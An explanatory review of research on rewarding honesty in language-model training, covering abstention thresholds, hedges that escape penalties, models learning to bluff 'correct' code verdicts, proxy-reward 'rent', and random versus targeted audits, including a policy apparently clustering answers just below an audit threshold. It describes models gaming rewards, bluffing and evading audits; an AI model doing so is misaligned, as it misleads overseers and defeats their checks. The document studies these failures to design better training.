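Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *k* and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it earns on average:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *k*

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds 50% if the penalty is 1, 75% if it is 3, and 90% if it is 9. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

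Developers can set the confidence threshold for answering by varying either the penalty for a wrong answer or the reward for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) keeps the reward for abstaining at 0 and varies the penalty, from 1 for homework help to 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require 99% confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is *a*, the threshold is (1 + *a*) ÷ 2, so a reward of 0.5 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 in the first scheme.

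Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for abstaining. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues think this helps explain why confident falsehoods survive training, since developers want high scores. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates.

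They propose adding a confidence target to the instructions for existing benchmarks. For a target *t*, a wrong answer would carry a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). (Their text gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the target makes the test fairer, because without it only a model that is always right can be best at every threshold. It also lets evaluators check whether a model follows the instructions, since one that does should answer fewer questions, with fewer errors, as the target rises.

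### Hedges that escape the penalty

Many replies fall between an answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions, but their formal analysis only classifies replies as correct, wrong or abstaining. To train a model on such a reward, developers have to decide which category each intermediate reply belongs in.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer about someone's birthday and deducts 9 for a wrong one. A model is 94% sure of the exact date and 95% sure of the season. If the grader accepts either level of precision, the date scores 0.40 on average and "sometime in autumn" scores 0.50, so the model does better by withholding the date. To prevent this, the grader has to specify how precise an answer must be or reward precise answers more.

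Another kind of hedge keeps the detail but weakens the claim, as in "it may be 30 September". Suppose the grader gives this hedge half a point if the date is right and nothing if it is wrong. With a penalty of 3 for wrong plain answers, the hedge always earns at least as much as abstaining, and more than a plain answer until confidence reaches about 86%. The model therefore never has a reason to say "I don't know", and the 75% threshold no longer applies.

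The remedy is to penalize hedged errors too. If a hedged answer scores 0.5 when right and -0.5 when wrong, the model does best by abstaining below 50% confidence, hedging between 50% and 83%, and answering plainly above that. Readers can then infer from a hedge roughly how confident the model is.

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number, then score that number. Damani and colleagues, whose work Bottman and Oblomkov discuss, combine a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the weight on correctness must exceed the weight on calibration. Otherwise, a model with a doubtful answer could earn a higher reward by giving a certainly wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

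None of this helps with claims that are too vague to check. In a biography, a grader can check a date of birth but will struggle with "her influence was considerable". If a model can lose points only for checkable claims, training favours vague ones.

### A verdict that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov study a case where the safe reply is a false assurance. A model reads a Python function and has to decide whether it is correct. If the function has a bug, the model can prove it with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm this. But no set of tests can prove that a function is correct. The reward therefore has to pay for "correct" without proof:

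| Model's reply | Function has a bug | Function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Buggy", with a valid counterexample | *r* | Cannot occur |
| "Buggy", with an invalid counterexample | 0 | 0 |
| "Correct" | *b* | *b* |

Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability *p*, the attempt earns *pr* on average, which is more than the bluff when *pr* is greater than *b*. One model found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time, and a bluff earned 0.3, so *r* had to be above about 0.41.

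The comparison also holds when training with GRPO, which Bottman and Oblomkov use without dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers about a buggy function are bluffs and the rest are attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of 0.75 × (*b* − *pr*), and each attempt has an expected advantage of 0.25 × (*pr* − *b*). Changing the mix of bluffs and attempts changes the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

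As in the abstention rule, the model chooses between a guaranteed reward and an attempt that might fail, but here the guaranteed reward goes to the bluff instead of to "I don't know". Adding *k* to the abstention rule's rewards of 1, 0 and −*k* gives 1 + *k* for a right answer, *k* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and doesn't change comparisons within a group. Setting *r* to 1 + *k* and *b* to *k* then gives a threshold of *p* = *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

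The developer can't solve the problem by setting *b* to zero, because the model would then have no incentive to recognise correct functions and could learn to call everything buggy.

### The pull of the correct functions

When the model sees a correct function, "correct" is the right verdict, and training makes it more probable. Some of this change spills over onto buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov account for it with a correction term, κ. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions if:

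*p̃r* ÷ *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ*c*) ÷ (*W*ₜ*b*)

- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how unsettled the verdicts are on buggy and correct functions. If the model calls a function buggy with probability *h*, the function adds *h*(1 − *h*), which is ¼ for a coin flip and zero once the verdict never varies.
- *c* is how much more "correct" earns than "buggy" on a correct function. In the code task this is simply *b*.
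- *s* is how far an update on correct functions shifts the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy functions.
- *p̃* is the success rate of the attempts, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts.

For the model with the 73.5% success rate, κ was about 0.92 before training, so the starting threshold for *pr* ÷ *b* was about 2.1. But κ shrinks as the verdicts on correct functions settle. A run that starts between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore become less honest at first and then recover, if enough attempts remain. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the model identified fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100.

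Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation by training the same model on buggy functions alone. The dip disappeared, and the model identified 92% of buggy functions after ten steps. But by step 30, it also called every correct function buggy.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments used puzzles in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. The model has to decide whether a goal follows from the given facts and rules. It can certify "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A program can check both, so Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved "derivable" verdicts to imitate the code task. When they rewarded only valid certificates, the models stayed 90 to 99.5% honest. So where both verdicts have certificates, the developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only valid certificates.

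They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles or buggy functions that the model labelled as such. In a seventh test, on grade-school mathematics with an "I don't know" option, they used the share of problems the model answered. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. "Sharpened" models had first trained with a reward given only for valid certificates. All runs had the same outcome at each ratio in the last two columns, which are the nearest such ratios to the threshold.

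| Task and starting model | *p* | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

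No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, although the prediction used only a success rate measured before training. The evidence is weaker for code, where there is a wide gap between the ratios at which runs collapsed and those at which they survived, and each ratio was run only once.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether "bluff" is a fair word for the Datalog collapses. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. In the ten collapsed runs from the model with two-level proofs, the classifier still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones in 92 to 99% of pairs, so the activations still contained the distinction after the model's answers had stopped reflecting it.

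### The race below the threshold

In two of the seven tests, some runs survived at ratios just below 1 because the success rate isn't fixed. A checker rewards only valid certificates, so training makes the model better at producing them. Meanwhile, bluffing gets more reward and attempts become rarer. The model recovers if its success rate rises above *b* ÷ *r* before the attempts disappear, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

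A control experiment isolated the effect of the checker by rewarding honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. This lottery gave the same average reward as the checker at the start, but a better certificate did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

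The clearest comparison was on two-level proofs at a ratio of 0.95. In all four runs with the checker, the models lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68 and 85%, while the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Attempting only easy puzzles, which could also raise this rate, explained about 1 point of a 12-point improvement in the certificates the models produced during training.

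Bottman and Oblomkov then built a simulation of the race and recorded its prediction for three-level proofs at a ratio of 0.92 before those runs had finished. It gave each run with the checker a 4 to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, although they ended 20 to 47% honest, compared with 0 to 0.2% for the lottery runs. Three failures only weakly support a forecast that failure was likely, but the simulation also correctly predicted that every lottery run would collapse and that the runs with the checker would stay more honest.

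### Paying too much

A low reward for proof can encourage bluffing, but too high a reward can lead the model to call correct functions buggy, because the spillover works in both directions. A strong push towards "buggy" on buggy functions also affects correct ones, and above a ceiling it outweighs the push towards "correct" that those functions produce. For both code models, the estimated ceiling was a ratio of about 2.2.

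| | Qwen: buggy functions identified | Qwen: correct functions accepted | Phi: buggy functions identified | Phi: correct functions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| Ratio of 2, after 100 steps | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| Ratio of 3, after 100 steps | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models became much better at identifying buggy functions, but they labeled only about half of the correct ones as correct. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, Qwen's overall accuracy would go from 73% before training to 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi's would go from 69.5% to 72% and 69.5%. Even the better ratio produced only a small gain in overall accuracy, which can't be seen from the honesty figure because it covers only buggy functions.

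Bottman and Oblomkov suggest setting the reward *r* high at first and lowering it once the model has improved. In their main test, they sharpened the model on three-level proofs for 200 steps, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut *r* to 1.39 times *b*, below the original model's threshold but above the sharpened model's. Over the next 160 steps, honesty stayed at 67% or more in all three runs. When they trained the original model with that reward from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

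A similar schedule on two-level proofs kept the model 89 to 99% honest after the cut. When the generous phase used the lottery instead of the checker, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Generous payments therefore seem to help most when they reward better certificates, though this comparison includes only one run of each schedule.

The schedule used more training than the runs it beat, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not try it on code. It would be most useful there, because high payments did little harm to the other verdict on the Datalog puzzles.

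### When a model stops answering

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but training can change a model's behaviour on all of them at once. In the mathematics test, the starting model was right 70.1% of the time, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it with penalties on both sides:

- At a quarter of the threshold penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of problems.
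- At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%. Its accuracy had risen past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile.
- At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

In the last case, answering required 90% confidence. That confidence was evidently justified on the problems the model always solved, so a model following Chow's rule would have kept answering them. The run at 1.25 times the threshold came a little closer to this, abstaining on 11% of the problems the model had often got wrong and 1% of the rest.

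Complete abstention is hard to reverse. If all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* derives such a collapse when answering every question loses points on average. Bottman and Oblomkov report that *Honesty over Accuracy* found temporary over-abstention with one penalty and complete abstention with a harsher one. A developer who wants a high threshold may therefore have to raise the penalty gradually as accuracy improves.

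Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, can cancel the extra weight given to wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know", which scores 0, and one is an answer. If the answer is right and scores 1, its advantage is about +2.65. If it is wrong and scores −9, its advantage is about −2.65. The penalty and reward now have equal weight, so the confidence threshold for answering falls from 90% to 50%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* identifies this effect for groups with few answers. Without the division, the advantages would be about +0.88 and −7.88, and the threshold would stay at 90%.

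### Learning only from refutations

Another approach is to stop rewarding answers just because a checker failed to refute them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses three checkers that are better at rejecting answers than at confirming them. For code, the checker runs the few public tests that come with a problem. For logic puzzles, a program checks the format and permitted values but not the clues. For mathematics, the model checks its own solutions for errors.

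| Checker | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 100% | 20–67% | 82–91% |
| Logic constraints | 100% | 73–78% | 35–56% |
| Model checking itself | 96–97% | 44–46% | 9–13% |

Ordinary training treats every accepted answer as a success, even though many are wrong. The negative-only method makes rejected answers less probable and never directly reinforces an accepted one. The update for each rejected answer weakens once that answer is less probable than it was under the starting model. The method also multiplies the update by the share of answers in the group that passed. If none passed, it makes no change, because avoiding the failures doesn't show what would work.

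Xu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 16 attempts. It averaged 52.9% for the smaller model and 52.1% for the larger, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO. The method beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points on code and logic. In mathematics, where the checker missed about nine errors in ten, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

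For a user who receives a single answer, the results look quite different. These are the figures for the smaller model on competitive programming problems:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | GRPO | Negative-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Negative-only training greatly increased the range of problems the model could sometimes solve, but hardly improved its first attempts. The wider range is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. That seems feasible on these programming problems, because only about 17% of the programs that passed the public tests after training were wrong. It would be much harder on the logic puzzles, where about three-quarters of accepted answers were wrong even before training.

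In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, though training never used the hidden tests or known answers. They also trained the smaller model on one set of programming problems and tested it on three others. With negative-only training it solved 29.5% within 16 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the starting model. The gain therefore did not come only from familiarity with the problems. Long training could make the model's output increasingly random, so they had to choose a version saved before this happened.

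The method would probably not prevent bluffing. In the code-checking task, an invalid counterexample fails its check, but a bluff or an "I don't know" never does. Training that suppresses only failed replies would make the model attempt counterexamples less often and bluff or say "I don't know" more often. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks in which every reply had to be a full solution.

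### What might change in larger models

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for 30 to 200 steps. The comparison between *pr* and *b* should carry over to larger models, because it follows from the payoffs and the way GRPO compares answers. The success rate will differ, but a developer can measure it before training.

The dip, the race and the ceiling are less likely to carry over unchanged. All three depend on how far training on one item shifts the verdict on others, and this coupling was close to its maximum in these small models. A larger model may separate correct functions from buggy ones more cleanly, which would reduce the dip and raise the ceiling. The analysis also treats the verdict as a single choice at the start of the answer, so it doesn't describe a model that reasons at length before reaching a verdict.

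Bluffing could also become harder to notice as models get better at judging individual cases. In the Datalog runs that Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this, honesty fell and recovered together on easy and hard puzzles. But a more capable model might predict which bugs it can prove. At the ratio of 1.25, with *b* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.51, it would earn most by bluffing whenever its chance of finding a counterexample was below 59%. The model's overall honesty could then look good even though it approved the functions with the subtlest bugs.

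Increasing the reward for proof would lower this cutoff, but only slowly. An attempt with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if *r* is more than ten times *b*. For the Qwen model, this means a ratio above 7, far beyond the point where it began to reject correct functions. The alternative is to reduce the expected reward for bluffing, for example by auditing some of the "correct" verdicts and penalizing the model for those that turn out to be false.

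## Random audits with fines during training

Auditing only a few of a model's answers can make bluffing unprofitable, as long as the fine for failing an audit is large enough. This reasoning, which comes from the economics of crime and tax evasion, suggests that a developer could save money by auditing very rarely and fining very heavily. But when researchers tried this on language models in 2026, the rarest audits barely improved the answers.

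### How large the fine has to be

Suppose an unsupported claim adds *g* to a model's reward if nobody audits it. With probability *p*, an auditor does look, and the model then loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. On average, the claim earns:

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*

This is negative once *F* is greater than *g* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. The fine therefore has to exceed 49 times the gain if *p* is 2%, 19 times if it is 5%, and 4 times if it is 20%. (If the model keeps the gain and pays the fine on top, the multiples are 50, 20 and 5.)

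*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off for it. For risk-neutral offenders, who care only about the average outcome, only the product of the probability of conviction and the fine matters. Halving the probability and doubling the fine would deter them equally well for less money, because catching offenders requires police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker concludes that society would do best to push the probability close to zero and make the fine enormous. The case is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

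People with judicial experience tend to think that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker shows that this is true only of offenders who like risk, because they prefer a small chance of a large fine to a large chance of a small one.

Allingham and Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. According to Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic*, hiding some income pays if the tax rate is higher than the probability of detection times the penalty rate. This condition is the formula above, with the tax saved as the gain and the penalty minus the tax as the fine. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. Realistic audit rates are well below 10%, so by this condition nearly everyone should cheat. Sandmo suggests they might not because people may overestimate the chance of an audit, employers often report wages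 directly to the tax authority, and some people would feel guilty or fear the disgrace. A developer can't rely on any of these in training, where the model learns from the audits that actually happen.

Becker's argument suits training better than law enforcement in one respect. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, so fines deter some offences too little. A reward function has no such limit. Reinforcement learning also resembles a risk-neutral offender, because over many samples it pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward on average. In theory, auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 should therefore work about as well as auditing 20% with a fine of 5, with a tenth as many audits.

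### Reward that quality does not back

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this prediction by training small language models on a proxy reward and auditing them with a gold reward that took more compute. The language models and the proxy reward models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters. These larger models had also ranked the pairs of answers from which the proxies learned. On new pairs, the proxies used in training agreed with the gold ranking about 80% of the time.

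The researchers put both rewards on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average score of a reference set of answers. They call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent", after the economists' word for income that doesn't come from producing anything of value. To describe a whole training run, they use a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

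If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain does not reflect an improvement in quality.

Each run had 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven. Wang and colleagues used it without dividing by the standard deviation, so a larger fine has a larger effect.

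Without audits, 41 to 66% of the final proxy gain was rent, depending on the policy and proxy. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse, so the later training was mostly wasted rather than harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The researchers also asked the policies about 300 things that do not exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions. The policies and proxies came from the Qwen and Llama model families.

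| Policy | Invented details | Factual questions unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
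| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Both models already invented details most of the time before training, and training on the Qwen proxy made them do so almost always. Training on the Llama proxy changed behaviour much more. The policies trained on it mostly stopped inventing things, but they also stopped answering real questions and explained how to look up the answer instead.

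Neither proxy could check facts, and each gave answers about the same score whether or not they repeated a user's mistaken suggestion. Even so, the policies became no more likely to repeat such mistakes, presumably because doing so didn't raise their score. The Qwen proxy did reward invented details, scoring them 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. The policies therefore seem to have learned what the proxy rewarded without also learning every error it failed to penalize.

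The pattern has an exception. The Llama proxy initially scored the Llama policy's inventions about 0.56 higher than its admissions of uncertainty, yet that policy learned to deflect, perhaps because explaining how to look things up scored higher still.

### Three audit rates with the same expected fine

Wang and colleagues ran the audits on the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. An unaudited answer received the proxy reward as before. An audited answer received:

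gold reward − *F* × (rent above a tolerance)

The tolerance was the 90th percentile of rent before training, so about one in ten of the original answers would have been fined. An answer 0.4 above the tolerance would be fined 20 with *F* at 50 and 2 with *F* at 5.

The three main settings all had an expected fine, *p* × *F*, of 1. The researchers chose this value after short pilot runs. In those runs, expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and full use of the gold reward.

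In one of several controls, audits replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward but added no fine, which Wang and colleagues compare to collecting back taxes. In another, every answer received the gold reward. Because audits bring the gold reward into training, a policy could learn to score higher with the gold models without giving better answers. The main measure was therefore the final policy's win rate against the starting model on 300 prompts, as judged by two models from a different family.

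| Condition | Answers audited | *F* | Win rate | Capture index | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 | 1.67 |
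| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 | 2.24 |

Across the three main settings, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Audits at 2% barely beat no audits. The policy collected less unbacked reward, and the capture index halved, but the gold reward hardly changed and the answers were not noticeably better.

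Nearly all of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% added half a point, which is small compared with the variation between runs at 5%. The results are good evidence that auditing 2% of answers was too little in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that a developer who already audits 5% should audit more.

It is also unclear how much the audits improved the answers, because the judges and the gold reward sometimes disagree. Targeted audits had the best win rate of the partial schemes, but their gold reward was the same as without audits. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each answer the lower of two proxy scores, which raised the gold reward to 1.78 but cut the win rate to 61.4%. In a separate check on 444 pairs of answers, the judges agreed with the gold reward about 86% of the time. No people rated the audited policies' answers. The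 gold models also come from the same series, so they may share mistakes that neither an audit nor the capture index would reveal.

Only policies trained without audits were tested on questions about nonexistent things, so the experiment doesn't show whether audits reduce invented answers. They could well do so, since the gold models scored invented answers much lower than honest admissions of uncertainty.

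### Why rare audits did so little

Wang and colleagues think rare, severe fines make the training signal too noisy. Without audits, the lowest advantage any answer received was −1.3. With a 20% audit rate it was −7.5, and with a 2% rate it was −28.7. A few fined answers therefore dominated each update.

For example, suppose eight answers in a group are equally good and each has rent 0.5 above the tolerance, but only one is audited. If *F* is 50, that answer is fined 25. If we ignore the proxy reward it also loses, its advantage is −25, and each of the others gets about +3.6. Training therefore makes the other seven more probable even though they exploited the proxy just as much, and the effect is several times larger than that of any ordinary difference in quality. If *F* were 5, the fined answer's advantage would be −2.5 and the others would each get about +0.36.

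These chance effects cancel out over enough audits. But at a 2% audit rate, only about 10 of the 512 answers in each step were audited, compared with about 102 at 20%. At the lower rate, 85% of the groups of eight contained no audited answer, compared with only 17% at the higher rate. In those groups, rent was rewarded as much as it would have been without audits.

If noise is the explanation, the disadvantage of rare audits should shrink when each update uses more answers. A developer with batches a hundred times larger would have about a thousand audits per step even at a 2% audit rate. Wang and colleagues did not vary the batch size or train larger models, so the rate that worked for them may not be right elsewhere.

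The result agrees with the judges in Becker's essay, but probably for a different reason. Becker explained that the certainty of punishment has more effect than its severity because offenders prefer risk. A policy can show the same effect without that preference if there are too few audits for the fines to average out.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as in standard GRPO, would remove the extreme advantages, but it would also cancel much of a large fine, as it does with large penalties for wrong answers. Suppose four of the eight answers in a group cheat for the same gain, the other four are honest, and the fine is enormous. Averaged over the possible audit outcomes, training still favours cheating unless the audit rate is above about 25%. At a 20% audit rate, a fine of four times the gain would be enough under the deterrence formula, but no fine is enough in this case.

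*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a study of audits in GRPO, reports that one heavy penalty worked only for a while. At an audit rate of 0.1, cheating was 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer, cheating reached 44.9% within ten steps. This fits the idea that heavy penalties can't fully make up for rare audits, though other features of the training could also be responsible.

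*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports more success with frequent audits. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters using a verifier that rewarded correct answers and cheating equally. They then audited a random 25%, 50% or 100% of the answers the verifier accepted and used the results to correct the training signal. Correct answers became more common and cheating less common at all three rates. Even the 25% rate is higher than any Wang and colleagues used in their random audits with fines, so it remains unclear how rare audits can be and still work.

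### Equal fines but unequal incentives

The three main settings had the same expected fine, but they did not discourage rent equally. An audit also takes away the proxy reward, and frequent audits do so more often. For an answer with rent above the tolerance, the average reward is:

gold reward + (1 − *p*) × rent − *p* × *F* × (rent above the tolerance)

When *p* × *F* is 1, each additional unit of rent earns an expected 1 − *p* and incurs an expected fine of 1, for a net loss of *p*. All three fines were just above their break-even values of 49, 19 and 4, but the expected loss per unit was only 0.02 at the 2% audit rate, compared with 0.20 at the 20% rate. Even a perfectly risk-neutral learner with unlimited data would therefore have had less reason to stop adding rent at the 2% rate than at the 20% rate.

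This matters for the comparison between certainty and severity, because some of the advantage of frequent audits could come from the stronger incentive, or from training on the gold reward more often, instead of from less noise. Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by running audits without fines. At a 5% audit rate, these raised the win rate by 1.4 points over no audits, while audits with fines raised it by 4.3, so the fines evidently accounted for most of the gain at that rate. But they did not run this control at 20%, where audited answers made up four times as much of the training data.

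A cleaner test would equalize the net loss per unit of rent across audit rates. To match the loss of 0.20 at a 20% audit rate, *F* would have to be 59 at 2% and 23 at 5%, instead of 50 and 20. If the rare audits still did worse, noise would be the likely cause. I'd guess they would still do worse, since the fines would change only modestly and the extreme advantages would become slightly larger, but we can't tell from the existing runs.

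### Choosing which answers to audit

A developer who can audit only a limited number of answers could also choose the ones that look most suspicious. In their targeted scheme, Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than the Llama proxy did. They set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting model's answers. As the policy changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. With random audits, the rate doesn't drift because the developer fixes it.

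Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones. Per thousand audits, random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points over no audits, and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. The targeted policy's win rate was 2.2 points higher overall, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Comparing the methods per audit slightly understates the benefit of targeting, because additional random audits added so little. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many gold judgements as the targeted scheme and had a lower win rate (71.4% against 73.1%) but a higher gold reward. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either method.

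Targeted audits check every answer above the threshold and none below it, so a policy that learns the threshold can stay just under it, keeping its rent and avoiding the fine. Random audits prevent this because every answer is equally likely to be checked. Wang and colleagues credit this concern to Gans and Holden, whose 2026 paper *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* analyses when random checks deter agents that can hide what they do.

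The policy may have been avoiding some audits. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, and random audits produced no similar cluster. But this difference could be due to chance, and the audit rate rose, so the policy was not avoiding audits on a large scale. A more capable model, or the same model in a longer run, might learn to do so.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, penalizing failed audits reduced cheating more than changing which answers were audited. When an audit only replaced the reward with a stricter verdict, checking the eight groups with the lowest pass rates left cheating at 46.4%, no better than the 42.5% from checking eight random groups. When failing the audit also carried a penalty, checking the groups with the lowest pass rates reduced cheating to 0.04%.

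### What the audits cost

Each of Wang and colleagues' runs produced 307,200 answers. Checking a fifth of them is practical with two reward models as the auditor, but would be much less so with people. The participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* needed about four minutes per verdict, and the table applies that figure to the random audits.

| Audit rate | Audits per run | Hours at four minutes each | Gain in win rate per thousand audits |
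|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,144 | 410 | 0.10 points |
| 5% | 15,360 | 1,024 | 0.28 points |
| 20% | 61,440 | 4,096 | 0.08 points |

Auditing least often used the fewest resources overall, but it did not give the most benefit for the resources used. Becker's argument for rare punishment depends on deterrence staying the same when the audit rate falls and the fine rises, but here deterrence changed.

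Remedies that required fewer resources did worse than doing nothing. A length penalty shortened the answers from 424 to 152 tokens on average and lowered the win rate to 60.4%. Giving each answer the lower of two proxy scores had a similar effect on the win rate, as described above, but made the answers much longer.

A developer could also use the gold judgements to train a better proxy. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs of answers so that they could compare the model families fairly. With 20,000 pairs, its accuracy would have been about 87% instead of 80%. In a separate test, they used proxies to pick the best of 64 answers, without any reinforcement learning. The average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. The 5% audits required 15,360 judgements, which might therefore have helped as much if they had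 been used to train the proxy. Nobody has compared the two uses directly, and only audits can catch tricks that the policy learns after the proxy is finished.

Both uses need a trustworthy gold judgement, whether from experts, stronger models or later outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the gold models were also fixed and scored every answer sent to them. An auditor that is still learning needs an incentive to check carefully, so *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets the rewards of the model and its auditor together.

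## Training the auditor along with the model it audits

An auditor rewarded for catching errors has less incentive to inspect answers as the model it audits improves. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (May 2026), Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan of Princeton University treat this as a game between two models that are trained together. A solver answers questions, and an auditor chooses whether to inspect the answers.

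### What each model gains

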